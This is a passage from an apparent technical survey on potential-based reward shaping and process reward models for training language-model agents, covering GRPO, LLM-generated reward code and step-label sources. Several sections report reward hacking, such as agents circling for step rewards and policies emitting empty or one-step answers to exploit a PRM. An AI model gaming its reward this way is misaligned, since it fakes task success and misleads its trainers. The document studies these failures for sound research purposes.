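Suppose the shop's potential is 0 at the start, 0.25 once the agent has found the customer, 0.5 once it has chosen the right keyboard and 0.75 once it has also chosen the right thermostat. Completing the exchange earns a reward of 1. One policy always reaches 0.75 but never makes the exchange. Another completes the exchange in 40% of attempts and never finds the customer in the rest. If the potential isn't set to zero when a rollout ends, the first policy averages 0.75 and the second averages 0.4 × (1 + 0.75) = 0.70, so training pushes the agent toward the policy that never succeeds. If the final potential is set to zero, an agent that stops at 0.75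 loses that 0.75, and the averages are 0 and 0.4.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also set the final potential to zero when a step limit cuts a rollout short. This case is easy to miss in code because the state at a time-out may look like any other. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove an exception. If a task has a goal and every policy under comparison reaches it in time, a non-zero final potential does no harm, because it leaves the same extra term in every policy's return.

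The discount in F also has to match the one the trainer uses to add up rewards. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists this among its conditions. Suppose a trainer builds F with γ = 0.99 but then simply sums the rewards. With zero potential at the end, the total is no longer −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) but

$$-\Phi(s_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The extra term penalizes every step spent in a promising state. In a 50-step rollout with an average potential of 0.5, the penalties total about 0.25, a quarter of the reward for success.

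The potential may depend on the whole history, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* notes, so for a language-model agent it can use anything in the conversation so far. It may also change during training, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012, provided that each step uses the version in force when the agent left the old state and the version in force when it reached the new one:

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

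Bahrpeyma describes how stored experience can break this pairing. If the trainer keeps the old departure value but recomputes the arrival value with a newer potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the same potential restores the cancellation, but the learner's problem then changes slightly with each new version of the potential. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a predictor of response length as the potential, and recommends training the predictor beforehand and keeping it fixed.

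*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in finite tasks, for policies that control the software around a frozen language model. The shaped objective equals the original minus the average starting potential. In the paper's experiments, though, every potential is zero and the policy trains on the final score alone.

### What shaping does to a learner

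The theorem shows that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that it speeds up learning. One explanation of why it can do so comes from Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learners with the same experience. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). The shaped learner corrects its Q-value by a fraction of

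$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

and the other learner computes the same quantity, with Φ already inside its Q-values. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). This is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values behaves identically for both.

Shaping therefore acts as an initial guess that later experience can overwrite. This equivalence holds for tabular learners with a fixed potential, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks. A poorly chosen potential has the same drawbacks as poor initial values. Wiewiora notes that if initial values are too low, a learner may need exponentially many steps to reach the goal for the first time.

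Language-model policies usually have no Q-table, and many trainers use the full return from each step onward. With γ = 1 and zero potential at the end, the shaping rewards from step t onward add up to −Φ(s<sub>t</sub>). The weight on action a<sub>t</sub> in the policy gradient changes from the original return G<sub>t</sub> to

$$G_t-\Phi(s_t)$$

This is just a baseline. It depends on the state but not on the action, so its average effect on the gradient is zero:

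$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\Phi(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\Phi(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\Phi(s)\,\nabla 1=0$$

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives the same derivation for a reward recovered from demonstrations, and Canonaco and colleagues prove a discounted version. The potential can make updates less noisy, but it does not change their average direction. If the policy almost never succeeds, the average update stays close to zero however good the potential is.

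Potential-based shaping can also make the noise worse. Consider a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in a task with one decision. Without a baseline, the average squared weight on an action is 0.10. With a potential of 0.1, the policy's actual success rate, it falls to 0.09. With a potential of 1, the success rate of a perfect policy, it rises to 0.90. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows that, in a one-step task, a potential more than twice the expected reward increases the variance. Using the best policy's value function as the potential can therefore hurt a policy early in training.

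### Why the reward cancels under GRPO

Standard GRPO uses one total reward per rollout, although *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that some variants use rewards for individual steps. In the standard form, a correctly built potential has no effect. All rollouts in a group start from the same task, so the potential adds the same constant, −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), to every total. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, and the standard deviation doesn't change.

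For the shop's potential, with γ = 1, the numbers are:

| Rollout | Shaping rewards, in order | Shaping total | Total with outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges both items | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses both items, never makes the exchange | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Never finds the customer | 0 throughout | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as without shaping, so a group of failures still gives no learning signal. If the trainer didn't set the final potential to zero, the totals would be 1.75, 0.75 and 0, and GRPO could tell the two failures apart. But this is just partial credit, and it can change the best policy, as the earlier comparison of 0.75 and 0.70 shows. A reward that helps GRPO rank failures from the same start cannot also be guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

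*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines its shaping reward as a difference of potentials and sets the potential of the question to zero, so the shaping rewards add up to the quality score of the final response. It presents this as preserving the optimal policy, but the standard proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of the response, which would make the total zero. The score may still be a useful reward, but the standard proof doesn't show that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged.

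Shaping can speed up learning when the learner doesn't wait for the full return. Many algorithms *bootstrap*, which means they use an estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards still to come. The simplest estimate of an action's advantage is then

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where V is the value model. Early in training, V is close to zero everywhere and so is the reward, so finding the customer earns nothing. With shaping, it earns +0.25 at once, and the learner doesn't yet see the repayment at the end. A learner that discounts heavily, or looks only a few steps ahead, benefits for the same reason.

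The advantage is temporary. Once the value model has learned the shaped returns, it predicts V(s) − Φ(s) in place of V(s). Putting this into the formula gives

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\big(V(s')-\Phi(s')\big)-\big(V(s)-\Phi(s)\big)=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

which is the original estimate. Shaping therefore helps a value-based learner mostly before its value model is accurate.

An especially informative choice of Φ is the current policy's own value function, V. The shaped reward r + F is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), and its expected value is exactly the action's advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives. Suppose the policy succeeds 25% of the time from its current position and 40% of the time after a particular lookup. With γ = 1, the lookup immediately receives a reward of +0.15, even if the rollout later fails. To use this signal,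 the trainer has to credit each action with its own r + F, as TRACE roughly does for tool calls, rather than give every token the rollout's total. An accurate value function is hard to obtain, and GRPO was designed to avoid needing one.

The cancellation under GRPO also depends on what the software normalises. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) used a common implementation that treats each step as a separate training sample and computes the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group. The agents predicted features of their next observation and earned 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy. This bonus totalled at most 0.1 per rollout, compared with 10 for success, so it looked harmless.

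Multiplying Wang's extra reward by a small factor did not make it harmless. When all the rollouts failed, changes in prediction accuracy could supply most of the remaining variation, and dividing by the standard deviation then enlarged them to full size, whatever the factor. Runs on ALFWorld with factors of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed to success rates of 0 or 1%. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without the extra reward. The theorem did not apply to Wang's reward, which was not a true potential because it scored the policy's own predictions and not the state. But the division would enlarge a true potential's step rewards in the same way.

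### Where the potential comes from

Ng and colleagues recommend choosing a potential Φ that approximates V*, the best achievable return from each state. If Φ equals V*, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so a learner barely has to look ahead.

For a grid where the agent loses a point per step and 80% of moves go as intended, a natural guess is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. From 8 squares away, this predicts a return of −10. If the agent also has to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, the potential can count subgoals:

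$$\Phi(s)=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here, n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed for the whole task. With two flags collected and t = 40, the potential is −20. This potential doesn't reward the agent for returning to a flag it has already collected, whereas a bonus for touching a flag would.

A designer can also solve a simpler version of the task and use its values to set the added rewards. Canonaco and colleagues did this for a navigation task by keeping only the rooms and the connections between them. For a shop agent, the equivalent would be a checklist of what it has found and what it still needs.

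Even the true optimal value function, V*, can work badly as a potential. Müller and Kudenko tested it with Q-learning agents in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents with initial Q-values of 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps, while agents starting at zero improved quickly but took much longer to become reliable. Moving the initial values 0.01 away from zero fixed this delay. Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, because initial values are hard to control in a neural network. In theory this leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes which actions the agent prefers at the start.

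They also show that discounting can penalize small improvements. When the potential Φ(s) is positive, an increase in potential earns a positive reward only if it is larger than Φ(s)(1−γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, this threshold is about 0.005. This would matter for a potential defined on every token of a long response, where most tokens add very little progress.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

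In June 2026, Müller and Kudenko automated the choice of potential for simulated robot arms. Their method, described in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), needs only a short description of the goal and camera images from the agent's attempts. It works as follows:

1. The agent explores without guidance and stores images.
2. A small vision-language model sees random pairs of images and chooses the one closer to the goal.
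3. A second network learns a score for each image from these choices.
4. The method squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential, with zero for final states.
5. The agent trains on the shaped reward, collects new images, and the process repeats.

Limiting the potential to 0.9 keeps the reward for the last step positive. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so even if shaping subtracts a potential of 0.9, the agent still gains 0.1.

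The vision-language models were often wrong. On four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a drawer or a window, they chose the correct image in 48% to 59% of comparisons. Always choosing the image in the same position would have been correct 49.5% of the time. On these tasks, at least 80% of their answers favoured the second image. A different model was correct in 60% to 75% of comparisons on three kitchen tasks.

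The shaped agents still learned faster than agents with only the sparse reward, although the gains were slight on the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko also tested the usual alternative, which adds the learned score itself to the sparse reward. This method worked about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, where errors in the labels created lasting incentives to do the wrong thing. On the button-pressing task, shaping with the potential did better than a dense reward written by people.

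To test how much label accuracy matters, they replaced the model with a program that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents per setting to open a door. Labels that were at least 60% correct made learning faster. Agents given mostly wrong labels did worse than the sparse baseline early on, but they eventually learned the task, even when every label was wrong, and ended up ahead of the baseline. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from the agent moving around more, so the real labels may deserve less credit than the main results imply.

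These experiments used SAC, an algorithm that bootstraps from value estimates, so shaping could help. The same potential, correctly built, would have no effect on a language model trained with ordinary GRPO. The method also keeps updating its potential and recomputing the stored rewards, so the agent faces a series of slightly different problems. Each has the same best policy as the original task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will be stable as the problems change.

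### Reward code written by a language model

A language model can also write the reward as a program. Eureka, a system from 2023, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, tested hundreds of candidates in parallel simulations and used the results to write better ones. Text2Reward generated reward code from a description of the task and its environment. Neither requires the code to have the potential form, so neither guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

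*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied what goes wrong with such code. The main tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description of the puzzle and wrote a reward function in Python. An agent then trained with that reward function for 3,000 attempts using PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that uses a value model.

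The most damaging failure closely resembled the bicycle example. In a puzzle called DoorKey-8×8, one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect these rewards and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. Another common failure was misunderstanding the software, such as using the wrong number for an action or reading a field that did not exist. Bonuses too small to have any effect were rarer.

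Their repair procedure trains an agent for 500 attempts, checks the results and asks the language model to revise the function, up to three times. One check warns of possible reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed. Another warns that the shaping is too weak if both numbers are below 0.1. The final agent trains from scratch on the revised function. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs:

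| Puzzle | Sparse reward only | One generated function | After repairs | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The repairs worked best on puzzles with clear subgoals that agents could hardly solve with the sparse reward alone. Generated rewards lowered performance on LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent often succeeded without them. The extra practice during the checks doesn't explain the gains, because agents given only the sparse reward and the same total number of attempts reached just 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8.

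Whether diagnosing the failures caused the improvement is much less clear. When the language model received only the numbers and a request to improve, the success rate fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it also received a general list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis of its own function, the success rates were 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the list, which a trainer can include in the first prompt.

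Wang and colleagues tested this with three language models and two puzzles. All the models got the list and a complete description of the software before writing their first function. With this prompt, the functions used in training no longer showed the misunderstandings of the software. Repairs then changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first function already led to 99.5% success on DoorKey-8×8, which left little room for improvement.

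Trying several reward functions may work as well as repairing one. Training on the best of three functions, chosen after a brief test of each, reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. A small search that revised its better candidates, using as many model calls and attempts as the repair procedure, had higher averages than repair on both puzzles, though the differences could be chance. These results fit another finding from the same study, that about 96% of the variation in success on DoorKey-8×8 came from which reward function the agent got and almost none from the randomness of training. A bad function can therefore make every run that uses it fail, and a short test to detect this takes little compute.

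The automatic checks can themselves cause harm. Simulated running and hopping tasks have no final success to record, so the success rate was always zero while the reward was in the thousands. The check reported reward hacking every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, the repaired functions led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the default reward with the same amount of training. Turning off this check did not clearly improve the results, probably because the hopping agent mainly needed more training.

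A more direct way to guard against walking in circles would be to have the language model write the potential and let fixed code compute the reward from it. A bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key would become a potential that is 0.2 higher while the agent carries the key, so dropping the key would take the 0.2 away again. A reward for every step forward could not be converted this way, because a walk that returns to the same state cannot raise the potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system using language-model feedback in its rewards should adopt this form or justify not doing so. Wang and colleagues did not test such a version, so it is unknown whether it would match the 97.6% that their repaired functions reached on DoorKey-8×8. The potential could speed up learning with PPO, because PPO has a value model, but not with ordinary GRPO.

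## Training a model to score each step

In a grid puzzle, a program can assign rewards by checking whether the agent carries the key. But no short program can check whether an arbitrary line of reasoning follows from the one before, so developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score each step of a solution.

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. The developer splits each solution into steps, often at line breaks, and attaches a label c<sub>t</sub> of 1 or 0 to the end of step t. From the problem and the solution up to that point, the model computes a probability p<sub>t</sub>. Training reduces the loss

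$$-\sum_t \big[c_t\log p_t+(1-c_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

which is small when the probabilities match the labels. The trained PRM can then score all the steps of a solution in one pass. What its scores mean depends on what the labels recorded.

### One solution, three scores

Suppose a policy correctly solves 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, where the answer is x = 11, in 60% of attempts. In one attempt, it writes the four steps below. The chances of success are invented for illustration.

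| Step | Correct? | Chance of success after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We need the x that makes both sides equal. | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2. Expanding gives 3x − 6 = 2x + 5. | Yes | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 3. So x = 5 − 6 = −1. | No | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 4. Check: the left side is −9, the right side 3. The sign was wrong, so x = 5 + 6 = 11. | Yes | 1.00 | +0.70 |

A PRM's score can represent any of the last three columns. *Correctness* is whether the step is right. *Value* is the chance that the policy will reach the right answer from that point. *Progress* is how much the step changed that chance. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li et al., 2024) sets out all three definitions and uses progress.

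Step 1 is correct but useless, so it gets the full score for correctness and zero for progress. Its value of 0.60 reflects only how easy the problem is. Step 3 is wrong but still has a value of 0.30, because the policy sometimes corrects its mistakes. Step 4 gets the highest progress score. It is correct by itself, but some labelling schemes count every step after the first mistake as wrong.

### Labels from people

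Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution to a primary-school problem. A step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Steps before the first major mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, so step 4 above would be incorrect. The researchers removed about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

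These labels made little difference. When a PRM helped choose among 96 solutions to each problem, 14.1% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Among the correct answers, 3.5% had faulty reasoning with the PRM and 4.4% with the other model. This gap is smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The 3.5% would fall to 0.5% if a solution counted as faulty only when both annotators found a mistake, and rise to 6.5% if one annotator was enough.

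Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels on harder problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels (1,085,590 before filtering) on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Most of the solutions had wrong final answers but were rated highly by the latest PRM. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the annotators, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

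The annotators marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. They were instructed to mark a step neutral if it was correct and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress. The dataset therefore contains some information about progress, but the researchers counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions. They scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities, then picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem. This method solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 77.4% when neutral steps counted as negative.

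The PRM still accepted some plausible mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of Bob's six balls have the same colour, and returning either one makes the bags match, so the answer is 1/3. The solution counted only one of these two balls and gave 1/6, and the PRM missed the error.

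Labelling stopped at the first negative step for most of PRM800K, so the data contain few repairs like step 4. This is a limitation for current reasoning models, which often check and correct their own work. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong step can even help by ruling out an approach.

Human labels are expensive, but they don't tie the PRM to one policy, as *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes. Developers can also have a language model label the steps and check a sample by hand. For *PRO-Step* (2026), QwQ-32B labelled the steps of search-based question answering. The researchers also labelled 50 attempts themselves, and their labels matched 84% of the model's.

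### Labels from finishing the solution many times

Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced the annotators with Monte Carlo estimation. A policy finishes the solution several times from the end of each step, and a verifier checks the final answers. The step's *hard* label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer, and its *soft* label is the fraction that do. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its PRM to predict the soft labels.

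Both kinds of label estimate something closer to value than to correctness. Step 3 is wrong, but each continuation from it has a 0.30 chance of success. With eight continuations, at least one succeeds 94% of the time, so the hard label almost always marks the step as correct. The soft label averages 0.30, with a typical error of 0.16. Correct steps on hard problems can also be mislabeled. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time after such a step, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases and both labels are zero.

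Yuan and colleagues conclude that hard labels are too high and soft labels too low. But the soft label is too low only as a judgement of the step itself. As an estimate of the policy's chance of success, it is right on average, though it becomes outdated as the policy improves. It also counts a continuation as a success when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

Labelling ten steps with eight continuations each requires 80 extra samples. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting the data and training the PRM takes 38.8 times as much compute as doing the same for a reward model trained on final answers. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the extra samples by training a model to predict the final outcome and labelling each step by how much it changes that model's confidence. For an agent, Monte Carlo labelling also requires restoring the environment to its state after each step, which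 in the online shop includes the database and the conversation with the simulated customer.

### Progress under a second policy

The same continuations can measure progress, since a trainer only has to subtract the value before a step from the value after it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, showed that it matters whose progress this is. They weight each step in the policy gradient by

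$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),\qquad A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here Q<sup>π</sup> is the chance that the policy π succeeds after taking step a, A<sup>μ</sup> is the progress that the step makes for a second policy μ, called the *prover*, and α is the weight on progress.

If the prover is the policy itself, the expression becomes (1 + α)Q<sup>π</sup> − αV<sup>π</sup>. The second term is just a baseline, so the average update points in the same direction as before and is only larger. A different prover adds information, but only if its success rate differs between good and bad steps. A simple way to get a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. Suppose the policy succeeds 4% of the time after a good step and 1% after a bad one:

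| Attempts K | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| 4 | 15% | 4% | 11 points |
| 32 | 73% | 28% | 45 points |
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 8 points |

A very strong prover succeeds from almost any step, so its success rate is about the same after a good step as after a bad one. The best number of attempts, K, depends on the difficulty of the problems. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, which used the prover to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

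They also found that rewarding the value under a strong prover, instead of the progress, led to reward hacking. The policies learned only to rephrase the question. Each rephrasing earned a high reward because a strong prover can still solve the problem after any number of them, whereas a progress reward would be zero for these steps.

Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters were over 7 points more accurate on competition mathematics when trained with progress rewards than with an outcome reward model. Training with progress rewards was also about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, even though they soon surpassed it. These results are from 2024, on models that are now old, and the method still requires the sampling needed for Monte Carlo labels.

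Setlur and colleagues relate their reward to potential functions, but the guarantee from potential-based shaping does not apply because each step gets credit only for its own change in the prover's value, without the later changes that would cancel it. The reward can therefore influence what the policy learns, but it can also train the policy to choose steps that work well for the prover over steps that work well for the policy itself.

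### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step scores without labelling any steps. They train a language model π<sub>φ</sub> to recognise successful solutions, but define its score for a solution y as a log-ratio to a fixed reference model:

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Training pushes this score up for solutions that the verifier accepts and down for the others. Because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, the score is a sum over tokens, and each token has its own share:

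$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

The running total acts as a value and each token's share as progress. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total is a kind of average of the final scores of all possible continuations. It lies between the plain average (as in a soft label) and the maximum (as in a hard label). A smaller β moves it towards the maximum. But the equation holds for any pair of language models, even untrained ones, and it averages the model's own scores, so it doesn't prove that the partial scores are accurate.

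Cui and colleagues built a training method on this formula, called PRIME. The policy, the PRM and the reference all start as copies of the same model. In each round:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and the verifier checks them.
2. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM trains on the verifier's results.
4. The policy trains on the outcome reward and the token rewards together.

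PRIME needs no extra rollouts, although it has to train and run a second model. After 240 training steps, the model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for a model trained on the outcome reward alone. PRIME also took 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward as outcome-only training. The PRM had to be updated during training, because one trained beforehand on additional data and then frozen became less accurate as the policy changed.

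It is less clear that the gain comes from finding the good steps. With no discounting, and before PRIME subtracts the group averages, the weight on a token is

$$r_o(y)+\sum_{s\ge t} r_\phi(y_s)=r_o(y)+r_\phi(y)-v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

where r<sub>o</sub> is the verifier's reward and v<sub>φ</sub> is the running total before the token. The last term depends only on the text so far, so it is a baseline. On average, then, the token rewards have the same effect as adding the PRM's score for the whole solution. When Cui and colleagues used the PRM only for the baseline, which removes r<sub>φ</sub>(y), the results were much worse. Much of PRIME's benefit may therefore come from having a second, more finely graded outcome score.

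Later work also questions the token scores. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the scores of complete solutions, but the method then uses the scores of incomplete ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) says the token rewards are noisy and often generalise poorly beyond the training data.

### Training without any labels

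*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, May 2026) removed the verifier as well. Its method, uPRM, uses a language model's existing ability to judge whether a step is correct. Given a supposed first mistake, uPRM inserts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the mistake, then computes the probability the language model assigns to these signs.

For the algebra solution, suppose the language model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after steps 1 and 2, and a minus sign 0.6 after step 3. Placing the first mistake at step 3 then scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49. If a plus sign after step 4 also has a probability of 0.9, the claim that there is no mistake scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.29, so step 3 is the better guess. (The method adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

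uPRM scores about 13 solutions together, so that the guessed signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The PRM then learns, by reinforcement learning, to choose positions with high joint scores. This has a weakness: the joint score can be high when every solution gets the same verdict, such as "no mistake" throughout, because the examples then agree with one another. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty for batches in which more than about three quarters of the verdicts are "no mistake" or "mistake at the first step".

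uPRM was trained on the PRM800K solutions without their human labels, using a 14-billion-parameter language model. Training took 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on the labels. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, uPRM found it in 34% of flawed solutions. The language model it started from found it in 19% when judging each solution separately.

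This made little difference when the task was to choose the best of eight solutions. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, uPRM scored 60.1%, while nine PRMs trained with human, Monte Carlo or outcome labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Choosing perfectly every time would have scored 69.1%.

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE, a method that judges a solution by roughly its worst step. The table gives average accuracy on the same benchmarks. An asterisk marks scores from the last usable saved model in setups where reward hacking ended at least one run early.

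| Policy | Verifier's reward only | PRM with human labels only | uPRM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | No usable model | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | No usable model | 48.6* |

### How the labels shaped the reward hacking

With the human-label PRM, the Qwen2.5-7B policy collapsed after about 30 training iterations. It began to give empty answers or just a couple of line breaks, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. With uPRM, the policy collapsed at around iteration 100, when it began to write one sensible opening step and stop. When asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote the two equations to solve but didn't solve them, and received a score of 0.99.

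Both PRMs score correctness, which helps explain these failures. An answer that stops after a correct opening step contains no mistake, and neither does an empty answer, so the policy can score well without finishing the problem. Adding the verifier's reward on 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent the collapse. In one comparison, with the smallest policy and the human-label PRM, hacking began earlier when this reward was added.

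The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training procedure, since one learned from human labels by supervised learning and the other learned by reinforcement learning. To separate these causes, Gadetsky and colleagues used uPRM to label the PRM800K solutions and trained a third PRM on those labels by supervised learning. With this third PRM, the policy stopped giving empty answers but still hacked the reward, now by writing a complete solution as one long step. They conclude that the type of reward hacking depends mainly on the pattern of the labels and less on the training procedure.

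The experiment supports this for the empty answers, but it covers only one policy model and omits the reverse test, in which a PRM would learn the human labels by reinforcement learning. The researchers also count stopping after one step and writing everything in one step as the same type of hacking, although only the second gives the user an answer. The training procedure may therefore still affect how harmful the hacking is.

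### Choosing a label source

If a reliable verifier exists and the policy sometimes succeeds, implicit rewards are the easiest place to start, because the PRM can learn from rollouts already generated for training. They don't help when the reasoning must also be correct, since the verifier accepts correct answers reached through faulty steps.

Monte Carlo labels make sense when the trainer can restart the task from the middle and collect the extra samples. Soft labels are usually better, because hard labels count too many repairable mistakes as correct steps. If the policy succeeds so rarely that most labels are zero, a moderately stronger prover can provide more signal. If even the prover always fails, the continuations provide no information, and the labels have to come from people or a language model's judgement.

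Correctness labels suit tasks without a verifier and tasks where the user will rely on the reasoning. A language model can produce most of the labels, with people checking a sample, and uPRM is an option if there is no budget for labelling. All of these PRMs need a separate reward for finishing the task. The uPRM results show that accuracy at finding mistakes is a poor basis for choosing between PRMs, so the trainer should also test how easily a policy can exploit each one.

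Whatever the source of the labels, it helps to mark about 50 solutions by hand before training the PRM. The sample should include steps that only restate the problem and mistakes that a later step corrects, because these cases show which of the three meanings the labels have.

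## Turning step scores into a training reward

A PRM scores each step, but reinforcement learning maximises a total, so the trainer has to choose how to combine the scores. The same PRM can lead to very different behaviour depending on whether the trainer adds the scores, averages them or takes the lowest.

### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. One reason is that it is hard to say where a step begins and ends in general reasoning. Another is that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, DeepSeek considered reward hacking inevitable with a trained PRM, and retraining the PRM takes extra compute and complicates the pipeline.

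DeepSeek found PRMs good at picking the best of several answers and at guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It gave no measurements to support this conclusion, and said its failures did not prove that the approach can't work. Later work has produced better automatic labels and delayed reward hacking. The definition of a step is still a weak point, and several policies have learned to exploit it by changing where their steps begin and end.

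### Adding the scores up

Three months earlier, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had measured the effect of simply adding PRM scores to the outcome reward. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 24.9% of the problems in a mathematics test before training and 30.6% after training with the outcome reward alone. With the PRM scores added, it solved only 11.2% after one pass through the data.

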